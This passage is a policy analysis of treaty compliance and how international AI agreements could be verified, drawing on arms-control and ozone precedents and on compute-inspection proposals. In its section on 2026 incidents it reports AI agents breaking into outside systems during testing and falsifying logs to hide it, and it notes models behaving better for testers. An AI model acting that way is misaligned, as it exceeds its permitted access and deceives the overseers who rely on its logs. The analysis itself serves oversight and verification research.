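Downs and colleagues compare the argument that good compliance shows enforcement is unnecessary to the reasoning of a school board member who supports cuts to music budgets. She goes to concerts in her own district, where orchestras now rehearse much less, and in a rival district that has made no cuts. She hears about equally few mistakes in both and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But her district's orchestras may have switched to easier music. Governments likewise avoid negotiating treaties they expect to break, so a good record of compliance doesn't show that they could keep a harder treaty without enforcement. Downs and colleagues define a treaty's depth as how far it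 makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

In one model of a tariff agreement, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent, and each can cheat on an agreed cut until the other retaliates. As the cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. Two rounds of retaliation are enough to make cheating on a cut of 5 per cent unprofitable, but even permanent retaliation could support a cut of only about 37 per cent. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, but in general a deeper treaty, one that requires larger changes from its members, needs a heavier penalty for cheating.

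Most of the American arms control agreements that Downs and colleagues examined were shallow. SALT II, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979, reduced the number of launchers but left room for the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was more ambitious, and its members breached it many more times. For example, the Japanese cruiser Atago exceeded its announced size by 20 per cent, a breach that is hard to blame on vague wording or a shortage of skilled officials.

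Trade rules changed as the argument would predict. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a country that lost a dispute could veto the ruling. When governments agreed to much stricter rules in the 1990s, they also made rulings and retaliation automatic unless every member objected. Downs and colleagues doubt that governments would have accepted the stricter rules otherwise.

Nobody can observe what a state would have done without a treaty, so judgements about a treaty's depth are open to dispute. Downs and colleagues accept that the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles looks deep, because it eliminated a class of weapons with no provision for punishing violations. But they suspect that political change in the Soviet Union explains the elimination. A determined sceptic could find a similar cause behind any successful treaty. The missile treaty did let each side inspect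 the other's bases, and it lasted until 2019, when the United States left after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile.

The Chayeses' remedies would help a country that wants to test AI models but has no trained evaluators. They would do little about a developer that understands a rule and expects to gain by breaking it.

### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 and bans its members from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. It has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

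The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspection system, and expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work went on in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that also did civilian research. Tens of thousands of people worked on the programme, which prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a breach but couldn't prove it, and Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

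No one imposed a serious penalty. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed in 1992 to visit each other's sites, but the visits stopped within a few years. Other countries then negotiated an inspection system, which the United States rejected in 2001. American officials argued that inspectors would be unlikely to catch cheats and might expose the secrets of defence laboratories and biotechnology companies. AI developers could raise the same objections to inspection.

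The American record illustrates selection, since President Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed. The United States mostly promised to continue a policy it had already chosen. The norm did not stop the Soviet weapons program, and its influence on Soviet conduct is visible mainly in the program's secrecy. Soviet officials lied about Sverdlovsk instead of defending a right to make such weapons, which suggests that they expected condemnation.

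Without inspection, the treaty also failed to reassure anyone. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed that the United States had given up biological weapons. The United States had done so, but it had no accepted way to show it.

### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has a much stronger inspection system. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks what members declare and watches them destroy it. By July 2023, members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. The convention is a deep treaty by Downs's definition, at least for the United States and Russia, which held most of the stocks. However, the two countries had already agreed in 1990 to destroy most of their weapons.

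OPCW inspectors also visit private chemical plants, because some ingredients of chemical weapons have ordinary industrial uses. Each member passes laws that require its companies to declare certain chemicals and admit inspectors. Chemical industry associations helped design procedures that protect commercial secrets. These inspections are probably the best precedent for an international body that inspects companies, although the companies did not have to give up their most valuable product.

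Syria shows where the inspection system was weak. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds and the United States threatened air strikes. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries removed and destroyed, but it had not declared everything. In April 2017 its air force used sarin again, in the town of Khan Shaykhun. A joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW attributed that attack to Syria that October, and a separate OPCW team later attributed several other attacks to Syrian forces. Any member can request a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, but none did in the treaty's first 25 years.

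Russia's veto protected Syria from punishment by the Security Council. The United States bombed Syrian targets in 2017, and again with Britain and France in 2018. The OPCW's members could do less. In 2021 they voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's right to vote in the organisation. The suspension used the power that comes from procedure, but a government already fighting for survival could easily do without the vote.

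The norm against chemical weapons still had some influence. In 2013 it helped turn a massacre in Syria's civil war into an international crisis, although the threat of bombing did more to make Syria join the Chemical Weapons Convention. The norm also gave other governments a reason to fund years of investigation into chemical attacks. Syria and Russia denied the attacks rather than justifying them, and the inspectors' laboratory results made those denials much harder to believe.

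### Nuclear safeguards

States without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty promise not to acquire them, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks their nuclear material. Until the 1990s, the checks covered the uranium and plutonium that a state declared, and inspectors made sure that none of it had disappeared.

Iraq passed the IAEA's audits while it was trying to build a nuclear bomb. Inspectors regularly visited the Tuwaitha research centre and accounted for the declared material there, while Iraqi scientists worked on enriching uranium in other buildings on the same site and at secret sites elsewhere. The IAEA discovered the extent of the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and had to admit inspectors with much wider powers.

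In 1997 the agency's members agreed on stronger rules, called the Additional Protocol. It requires a state to give more information about its nuclear work and lets inspectors visit more places and take samples that can reveal tiny traces of undeclared material. More than 140 states have brought it into force, but a state can refuse it.

With better inspection, the agency caught North Korea earlier. In 1992 its analysis of samples indicated that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. North Korea refused the agency's request to see two suspected waste sites. It left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The Security Council then imposed sanctions, but North Korea kept its weapons. Other governments had more than a decade's warning but found no penalty they could safely impose that was heavy enough to work.

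Inspection also failed to restrain the strongest state. In March 2003 the IAEA reported that it had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The United States invaded Iraq that month anyway. Keohane and Martin argue that information changes what states do, which assumes that governments want to be persuaded by it.

Nine states have nuclear weapons, far fewer than many people expected in the 1960s. It is hard to say how much of this the norm against acquiring them explains. Many of the states that could have built a bomb had American protection, and the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon their programmes. The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably made that pressure easier, since American officials could ask allies to keep a promise instead of just making a demand.

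### Landmines

The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines is a test of what a norm can do without great powers. More than 160 states joined, but the United States, Russia and China did not. The treaty has no permanent inspectors. Members report on themselves, and a network of campaigners publishes a yearly review of every country. Campaigners can often detect mine use because mines stay in the ground and injure civilians for years, but hidden stockpiles are much harder to detect.

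Some countries that didn't join the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty still moved towards its rule. The United States hardly used anti-personnel mines after 1991, and in 2014 President Obama adopted most of the treaty's restrictions everywhere except the Korean peninsula. Here too, the treaty may not have caused the change, because Congress had already suspended mine exports in 1992. The change was also easy to undo. President Trump lifted the restrictions in 2020, President Biden restored them in 2022, and in 2024 Biden approved sending mines to Ukraine.

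Finland is better evidence that the treaty changed what a member did, because joining required more than a promise to continue an existing policy. Finland had relied on mines to defend its long border with Russia, and it destroyed about a million of them after joining in 2012.

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Finland gave notice in 2025 that it would leave the treaty, as did Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland. All five were out by the end of February 2026. Ukraine, which could not complete a withdrawal while it was at war, announced that it was suspending the treaty. Other members criticised these decisions but had no means of punishing the six countries.

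Realists would expect states to drop a rule that seemed to endanger their survival. They would have more trouble explaining why Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in the Mine Ban Treaty. Norway had hosted the negotiations in 1997 and has paid for mine clearance around the world, so leaving would have damaged a reputation it had spent decades building. But its border with Russia is much shorter than Finland's, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

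The five countries gave six months' notice before leaving, whereas the Soviet Union stayed in the biological treaty and secretly violated it. Leaving openly was better for other states, which could plan for the change. But open departures may weaken a norm more than secret breaches do, because other governments see that respectable countries no longer feel bound by it.

### The ozone layer

The 1987 Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, including the CFCs then common in refrigerators and spray cans. It is often called the most successful environmental treaty, but Downs and colleagues doubted that it required much change. They cited research suggesting that it mainly recorded cuts polluters were already prepared to make, and noted that most of the emissions reductions came before ratification.

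The Montreal Protocol became much more demanding after it was signed. It originally required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. In 1990 its members agreed to stop using them altogether, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for industrial countries forward to 1996. Companies had found replacements by then, which made the stricter rules far cheaper to follow. The first version may have been shallow, as Downs and colleagues thought, but it may still have given governments a forum in which to agree on deeper commitments.

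Members also agreed to stop trading in CFCs with countries outside the treaty. This made joining more attractive as more countries joined, much as in a coordination problem. Suppose a country gains 5 points by staying outside and continuing to use CFCs, but loses 2 points for each large market that refuses to trade with it. If two markets have joined, it loses 4 and stays out. When a third joins, it loses 6 and is better off inside. The economist Scott Barrett, whose early doubts Downs and colleagues had cited, later argued that the trade ban was central to the treaty's success.

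Members used help as well as threats, and set up a fund to pay for new equipment in developing countries. When Russia admitted in 1995 that it could not meet its deadline, it received international money to close its CFC factories, while the other members limited its exports of the chemicals. The Chayeses could cite the money as support for their view, and Downs could cite the export limits. Every UN member eventually joined the treaty.

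Scientists can also check the total because CFCs collect in the atmosphere. In 2018 they reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising for several years, although countries claimed to have almost stopped making it. Measurements from South Korea and Japan traced much of the increase to eastern China without anyone needing access to Chinese factories. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and by 2019 emissions had fallen sharply.

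The norm seems to have worked best here because governments wanted the same result, could afford it and could see whether it was happening. Support from the United States, which was a leading producer and pushed for strict controls, also mattered. But the treaty outlasted several changes of American government, and by then any member that left would have lost trade and influence.

### What carries over to AI

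The five treaties suggest that detecting a breach depends heavily on what kind of trace the forbidden activity leaves.

| Treaty | What exposed breaches or could have exposed them | Nearest counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | A deadly leak and defectors | Accidents and whistleblowers |
| Chemical weapons | Victims, and residues in soil and blood | Harm from a model in use |
| Nuclear safeguards | Records of material and traces on surfaces | Records of chips and their use |
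| Landmines | Mines in the ground and injured civilians | Incidents involving released AI agents |
| Ozone | Gas in the atmosphere | None that would reveal all training |

As with the landmine and chemical treaties, people outside the company may notice the harm if a developer breaks a rule about released models, because they can use the model themselves. A rule about training is harder to check. Training a forbidden model doesn't release a gas that a station in another country can measure, and a developer can copy a finished model far more easily than a state can make more plutonium.

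The Iraqi case applies fairly directly to AI. An inspector who sees only the data centres that a company declares can report honestly on them and still miss work the company is hiding. An AI agreement would therefore need a way to look for undeclared work and protection for staff who report it.

Trade measures might carry over too, since a few companies control the most advanced chips, just as a few companies made most of the world's CFCs. Members of an AI treaty could refuse to sell chips to non-members. But the ozone treaty included all the major producers and offered a replacement for the product it banned. No one can offer a developer a harmless replacement for the most capable model. If the United States joined an AI treaty and China did not, a ban on trade with non-members would also closely resemble existing chip controls.

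Inspection rules for AI would have to change faster than those for nuclear material did. The Additional Protocol came six years after the discovery of Iraq's nuclear weapons programme, but frontier AI developers replace their models within months. A treaty could let a technical committee update the tests inspectors use without a new round of ratification, much as the members of the Montreal Protocol can tighten limits on chemicals it already covers.

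Selection bias will probably be a problem from the start. The first states to ratify may have no frontier developers, and the first companies to sign may already do what the text requires. When researchers scored companies on the White House commitments, they had no earlier record to compare with. For a treaty, they could start keeping a record before anyone signs, noting how long developers test each model and how often they delay a release.

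Biological weapons are the closest precedent in that the same laboratory can make a vaccine or a weapon, just as the same data centre can train a permitted model or a forbidden one. But the United States found it relatively easy to give up biological weapons because it had nuclear ones, whereas developers and governments see advanced AI as extremely valuable. If a developer did stop, its rivals might carry on because they didn't believe it, as Alibek and his colleagues did after the United States gave up its biological weapons.

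## Whether an AI treaty can bind developers nobody can inspect

A developer that gave up a dangerous model would have trouble convincing its rivals that it had done so, but some promises are much easier to check than others. Anyone can find out whether a company has published a safety policy, but hardly anyone outside the company could tell whether its engineers have stopped using an unreleased model to help build the next one.

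### Five obligations and what outsiders can see of them

The table sorts five obligations that a treaty might contain, starting with the easiest to check.

| Obligation | What an outsider could see | How to check | How ready the check is | What escapes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | A dated document | Read it and compare it with earlier versions | Ready | Whether staff follow it |
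| Report serious incidents | A report, or harm to someone else | Compare reports with the accounts of victims and employees | Partly ready; needs an agreed definition and a legal duty | Incidents that nobody noticed or traced |
| Test models before release | Test results, and the model once it is on sale | Let outside evaluators repeat the tests | Ready where the company consents; shared methods are new | Models that never go on sale, and changes after the test |
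| Stay below a limit on training computation | Chips, buildings and power use | Inspect sites, trace chips and measure their work | Site visits are ready; most of the devices are not | Hidden data centres and disguised work |
| Limit internal use or research | Very little | Interview staff, protect whistleblowers and monitor chips | Interviews are ready but unproven | Small experiments and unwritten ideas |

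Anyone with a web browser could check the first obligation, much as METR counted the signatories of the Seoul commitments that had published frameworks. Incident reports are harder to check because a company that hides an incident looks the same as a company that had none. An inspector needs a second source, such as a victim or an employee, to tell them apart.

Testing before release leaves a different gap, because the developer can change the model after the test. Suppose a government institute tests a model on 1 May and finds it safe. The developer then trains it for another three weeks and releases it on 22 May. The institute's report may be accurate, but it describes a version that was never released. The institute could record a digital fingerprint of the model it tested, a short code that changes if any of the model's weights change, but it would need access to the company's servers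 to compare that fingerprint with the released version.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives three more reasons why checking public products is not enough. Such checks would miss models that a developer or government runs privately, for instance to produce disinformation. A dishonest developer might recognise the testers by their questions or internet addresses and make the model behave better for them. And a model's answers don't reveal how the developer trained it.

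### How inspectors could check a limit on training

Baker and colleagues wrote a working paper for RAND, a US research organisation, based on earlier literature and 18 expert interviews. It has not gone through formal peer review. They consider only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, and divide the inspectors' work into four questions:

- Did the developer produce its declared models in the way it claims?
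- Do those models, and the data and code behind them, have the properties the rule requires?
- Can the developer account for everything its known data centres did?
- Does anyone have a hidden data centre, or a large collection of chips spread over many places?

A developer that wants to cheat will choose the violation that inspectors are least likely to catch. If inspectors would catch 90 per cent of false claims about declared models but only 30 per cent of hidden data centres, the developer will build a hidden data centre, and the whole system will have only about a 30 per cent chance of catching it.

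The third question is how a data centre's computing capacity was used. For example, a hypothetical data centre with 20,000 chips can supply 1.8 million chip-days of work in 90 days. Its owner declares a training run of 1.2 million chip-days and says that serving customers took another 500,000. Inspectors then have to ask what happened to the remaining 100,000.

Inspectors could estimate a data centre's total chip use from its power consumption, but power meters have a margin of error. With a 5 per cent margin, 90,000 chip-days could go undetected, enough to run 1,000 chips for 90 days. In a data centre ten times as large, the same margin would hide 10,000 chips, which Baker and colleagues would count as a large project. So power meters need to become more accurate as data centres grow.

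Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways of collecting evidence. Three of them rely on hardware:

- Security features inside the chips could record traces of what the chips did. This could leave the least room for error, but a government would have to trust chips that it may suspect a rival of tampering with.
- Devices on the cables between chips could copy the data passing through and compare it with the declared work. Engineers could add some versions to existing data centres.
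- Power meters and similar sensors could estimate how much work the chips did. Inspectors would then repeat part of the declared training on separate, trusted chips to see whether they got the same result.

The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary spying. Governments could start these fairly quickly, but nobody knows how well they would work. A violation is more likely to be reported when more people know about it. As a rough example, if 200 employees know about a forbidden training run and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 87 per cent. With ten employees, it is about 10 per cent.

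Baker and colleagues outlined a plausible answer to every technical obstacle they identified. But they say that developers could probably get around the hardware methods until researchers make substantial progress, and that many of the devices don't exist yet. Much more work is needed to turn these outlines into devices that can survive an attack by a government with physical control of them.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates site inspections as possible now, but says they need a lot of staff and cannot provide continuous monitoring. It also describes a four-level scale for AI audits. The highest level includes short-notice visits, destroying sample chips to examine them, and constant monitoring for deception. The scale's creators called such high levels of assurance "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

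Enforcing export controls could give governments some practice with verification methods that could later support an international agreement. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes video inspections of data centres as relatively established, along with checks on whether a buyer's stated use of its chips fits its line of business. Audits of how much computing capacity cloud companies supply to each customer would be new. However, export checks follow chips abroad, so they might help the US government monitor a buyer in Malaysia without helping anyone monitor OpenAI.

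*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and finds that many measures appear in several of them. One of the eight, by Scher and Thiergart, describes up to a hundred measures.

### Limits on internal use and research

A limit on what a company does with its own models is harder to check, because the company can break it without building or selling anything. Baker and colleagues cite a possible solution from Scher and Thiergart (2024). A developer could encrypt a model so that it runs only on monitored chips, and monitoring those chips would then account for every use. Most other methods would miss a small team running one copy of a model.

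*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) is about how governments could check whether countries that agreed to ban certain research are complying. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and few people can currently advance the most capable systems, so inspectors could focus on a small number of data centres and researchers.

The paper also predicts that AI systems will take over much of the research. Automated research would probably use more chips, which would make it easier for sensors to detect. But fewer people would know about it, and an AI system that does forbidden research may not report its employer. In the whistleblower example, replacing 190 of the 200 employees with AI systems would reduce the chance of a report from 87 to 10 per cent.

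### Why slow detection can be as bad as none

Even a check that always detects cheating may detect it too late. For example, the two laboratories deciding whether to delay a model might face that decision repeatedly. In each period, a laboratory gets T while it secretly breaks the agreement, R if both comply, and P if neither does. It multiplies the value of a payoff by δ, a number between 0 and 1, for each period further into the future, so a low δ means the laboratory is impatient.

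Suppose the other laboratory discovers a breach after n periods and then stops cooperating for good. A laboratory that always complies gets R in every period, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). One that cheats gets T for n periods and P from then on, or [T(1 − δ^n) + Pδ^n]/(1 − δ). Complying is at least as good when:

δ^n ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and δ = 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.5. Complying is therefore the better choice if cheating is detected within six periods, since 0.9⁶ is about 0.53 and 0.9⁷ is about 0.48. Complying is worth 30 points in total, while cheating is worth 28.7 if it takes six periods to detect and 30.9 if it takes seven.

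| Case | Right-hand side | Longest delay that still deters cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 0.50 | 6 periods |
| Cheating is worth 9 instead of 5 | 0.75 | 2 periods |
| δ is 0.8 instead of 0.9 | 0.50 | 3 periods |
| The cheat gets 2 after detection instead of 1 | 0.67 | 3 periods |
| The cheat gets 3 after detection instead of 1 | 1.00 | None |

The last two rows probably describe AI best. A developer that has secretly trained a better model still has the model after its rivals find out. If the developer values that lead as much as continued cooperation, no inspection system is fast enough to deter it, and an agreement would need a way to remove the lead, such as forcing the developer to delete the model.

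The formula assumes that the other side eventually finds every breach and retaliates. It also has the same weakness that Stein saw in repeated games, because a company that expects one decisive race would have a very low δ.

### Who found the 2026 incidents

Real detection times are available for three sets of break-ins that AI agents carried out during testing in 2026.

| Incident | When it happened | Who brought it to light | When outsiders heard |
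|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents enter Hugging Face's systems | 11–13 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack; OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July | 16 July |
| An OpenAI agent enters an Australian health statistics portal | 18 June | OpenAI, which learned of it in August | The government on 10 September, the public on 23 September |
| Anthropic models enter three organisations' systems | From April | Anthropic, which disclosed the break-ins itself | 30 July |

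No regulator or international body appears to have discovered any of these incidents. Hugging Face learned of the attack within days but did not know whose agents were responsible. Australia learned of the intrusion into its portal 84 days after it happened. A later government review found that the agent had not reached sensitive personal data, so nobody suffered the kind of harm that might have exposed the intrusion sooner.

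A legal duty to report would have shortened only part of the Australian delay. OpenAI took at least 44 days to learn what its agent had done, and between 10 and 40 more days passed before the government heard about it. California's SB 53 gives large developers 15 days to report the most serious incidents after discovering them, but the delay in the formula starts with the breach.

84 days is within the limit of six periods if a period in the formula lasts a month, and exactly six periods if it lasts two weeks. But other incidents may have gone unnoticed. The ones that were found were also accidents on the companies' part, and a developer that broke a rule on purpose would try harder to hide it.

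AI agents may also hide their activity. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to conceal what they did by falsifying logs. Inspectors who relied on a developer's logs could therefore get a false account even from an honest company. This is a good reason to want sensors that the agents can't reach.

On 3 December the six companies that signed the White House accord met US officials and set dates for carrying it out. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company is to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 to monitor the safety of its models. Each is also to announce how it will keep its models from entering other systems in unexpected ways. An auditor with good access might have noticed the Australian intrusion before August, but Australia would have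 benefited only if the auditor had been free to tell it.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Framework Convention on AI relies on none of the technical checks. The Council of Europe's 46 members, the EU and 11 other states, including the United States, negotiated it for two years, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*. The European Parliament later approved the EU's membership by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to Sud.ua. As of October 2026, the convention needed four more ratifications before it could have a Conference of the Parties.

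The convention's exclusions would limit its effect on frontier developers even if every signatory ratified. Article 3 excludes national defence and allows parties to exempt activities that protect national security. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A lawyer could argue that an agent entering a government health portal meets that condition. But a laboratory that trained a dangerous model and kept it on its own servers would probably fall outside the treaty.

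The convention leaves most of the monitoring to its parties. Each must report to the Conference within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on how it applies the treaty to public authorities and private companies. Each must also have its own means of overseeing compliance. If Norway ratified, a Norwegian authority might therefore inspect a Norwegian company, but the Conference could only read Norway's report. Under the convention, parties should settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means.

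Some governments regard this flexibility as a strength. When North Macedonia signed, its justice minister, Igor Filkov, said that being able to fit the measures to each country's legal system was crucial for carrying them out effectively, according to the news site Meta.mk. Flexibility makes it easier for states to join but harder to identify breaches. One party could regulate private developers strictly while another only issued guidance, and both could claim to have chosen appropriate measures.

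The convention might still affect how courts and officials treat AI in public services, which is closer to its purpose. It is not an arms control treaty, so judging it only by its effect on OpenAI or DeepSeek would be unfair.

### What the US–China dialogue has produced

The United States and China, which have the leading laboratories, have so far produced less legal text than the Council of Europe. Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng and US treasury secretary Scott Bessent led a first round of talks in the United States in September 2026, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. At their Washington summit later that month, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the investor Stephen Wu asking whether the text defined an "incident" and who would be at each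 end of the channel.

Chinese negotiators seem to have had similar questions. Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* republished an article by Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, that set out three aims for the next talks: agree on which risks count as major, decide how to report incidents, and give China and other countries a full part in discussions of AI. The article said the reporting rules should cover which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what happens if a country fails to report. Reporting rules with deadlines and consequences for noncompliance would go well beyond what the two presidents announced in September.

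Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to require their companies to report serious incidents, which no US federal law yet does. They would then need to agree on a threshold for telling each other and assign technical staff to the work. If the OpenAI agent had entered a Chinese government portal on 18 June instead of an Australian one, and China had discovered the intrusion in July, American officials could not have explained it, because OpenAI did not yet know about it.

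The presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. But none of the written statements from the meeting included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In its own account, China said only that the two countries should prevent safety risks and keep AI under human control. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that the account mentioned no specific limits on military systems.

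Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers many more decisions but is vaguer. It could require a commander to confirm every strike, or only to approve an operation once before AI selects hundreds of targets. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Foreign inspectors would have even less chance of entering a military command centre than a commercial laboratory.

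On his return, President Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of their content or timing. The governments had scheduled another round of the dialogue for 27 November. Bessent had said earlier that month that he expected to exchange ways of testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange would be useful and fairly easy to agree on, since both sides can use a better test without giving up a model.

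These talks have produced a forum, a promised channel and a spoken understanding, but no published limit on either country's developers. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The talks may still help in a crisis, because each side would know whom to call.

### Whether verification or norms should come first

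People who want verification first argue that a government won't restrain its own developers if it can't tell whether its rival is doing the same. Baker and colleagues point out that a government that restrains itself alone could end up at a strategic disadvantage. Its restraint might also do little to reduce the danger, since the rival could build the same harmful system. Supporters of verification usually cite the ban on biological weapons as a warning, because governments adopted it without inspections and later failed to agree on any.

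The opposing view is that governments should begin with a general agreement and use it to build trust and expertise. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, took this position in September 2026 when proposing a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards. According to Biometric Update, he recognised that countries do not trust one another and suggested starting with comparable testing methods and cross-border incident reports. He pointed to the International Telecommunication Union for technical standards and the IAEA for verification.

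By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had backed negotiations by signing a declaration from Parliamentarians for Global Action, an international network. They argue that countries without major laboratories should have a say because those countries are putting the same models into government services and critical infrastructure. The General Assembly was due to discuss responsible AI on 15 December.

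A framework could also create demand for verification. Few companies will design a tamper-proof sensor for data centres if no government plans to buy one. Baker and colleagues want research funding, pilot projects and contests in which experts try to defeat the proposed devices. They expect this work to determine whether governments have well-tested tools or only a few early ideas when they eventually consider an agreement. A treaty secretariat with a budget could pay for some of this work and train the first inspectors.

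Starting with a framework has some historical support. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed its members to cooperate on the ozone layer without limiting any chemical, and the Montreal Protocol followed two years later. But governments also started with a framework on climate change in 1992, and global emissions kept rising for decades. The ozone framework led to quick results partly because affordable substitutes for the chemicals soon appeared.

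The time a treaty takes is a more serious objection for AI. The Council of Europe adopted its convention in May 2024, and more than two years later it was still not in force. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns that any AI institution would have to cope with AI developing faster than diplomacy moves, and with companies gaining too much influence over their regulators. A weak framework might also do harm if governments used it to claim they had already dealt with the problem.

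Governments that don't want an agreement can also stall by demanding verification first. No system will catch every breach, so they can always ask for better sensors. The delay condition is a more useful standard because inspectors only have to be quick and reliable enough to make cheating unattractive.

Whether inspection must come before a commitment probably depends on the obligation. Countries can begin sharing incident reports and test methods without inspectors, because each gains something even if others take part half-heartedly. But if the United States kept to a limit on training and China secretly didn't, or the other way round, the side that complied would lose ground without knowing it. Governments should therefore be able to detect a large forbidden training run before they promise to forgo one.

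The United States and China could test the methods before then by each letting the other's engineers attach sensors to a small data centre running an outdated model. The hosts would try to hide some work from the sensors, and both sides would learn how often they succeeded. Neither country would risk its best models, and the engineers could later become inspectors. The IAEA similarly opened in 1957, more than a decade before the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave it much of its present work.

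### Whether inspectors would have power of their own

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an agency that would check whether countries regulate their developers properly. The agency would also promote research and help countries share the benefits of AI. A separate agreement would bar countries from importing the most advanced chips unless the agency had certified their regulation.

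The threat would be strong because many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each of the items that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. But the countries where those chip companies operate would have to enforce the ban, so the agency's power would come from them. The agency would also have trouble using this threat against the United States, whose companies design many of the chips.

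The threat may also weaken against China. TechRadar quotes Bessent as saying that Chinese companies had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200 chip while they tried to develop their own, though he thought they were probably many years behind. Losing certification would do little harm to a country that makes all its own chips. Belfield acknowledges that the approach would be much less useful if developers found ways to train powerful models with far fewer chips.

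An inspectorate would depend on its members for money and access, but access would be harder to replace. If the United States paid half the inspectorate's budget, it could force the inspectorate to lay off half its staff by withholding one year's payment. Spreading the cost so that no member paid more than a tenth would solve most of that problem. But if the United States barred inspectors from OpenAI's laboratories, no other member could let them in.

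The agency would still have some influence that its members lacked individually. Its staff would decide which data centre to visit next and what to write in their reports. They would also see evidence from several countries, while each government saw mainly its own. A member could stop future visits, but the inspectors would still know what they had already seen. Closing a laboratory to inspectors just after a critical report would look like an admission, at least to governments that trusted the agency.

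Inspectors might report a breach that nobody then punishes, and in the delay formula that breach counts the same as one nobody finds. Baker and colleagues deliberately leave enforcement out of their study, and Biometric Update notes that Singapore's proposal has not settled whether an international body would have its own enforcement powers.

Hardware could give an agency more direct power. Baker and colleagues discuss tamper-proof hardware that would block forbidden work, so the same device would both check compliance and enforce the rule. If the agency held one of the hardware's digital keys, it could help stop a training run in Texas without asking an American court. That power would be dangerous for any organisation to have, and they advise requiring several parties to approve any such use.

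Members would still have to install the hardware voluntarily, and the United States or China could go on making chips without the locks. But once most of a country's data centres depended on locked chips, leaving the agreement might require years to replace several million of them, whereas a government can expel an inspector in a day.
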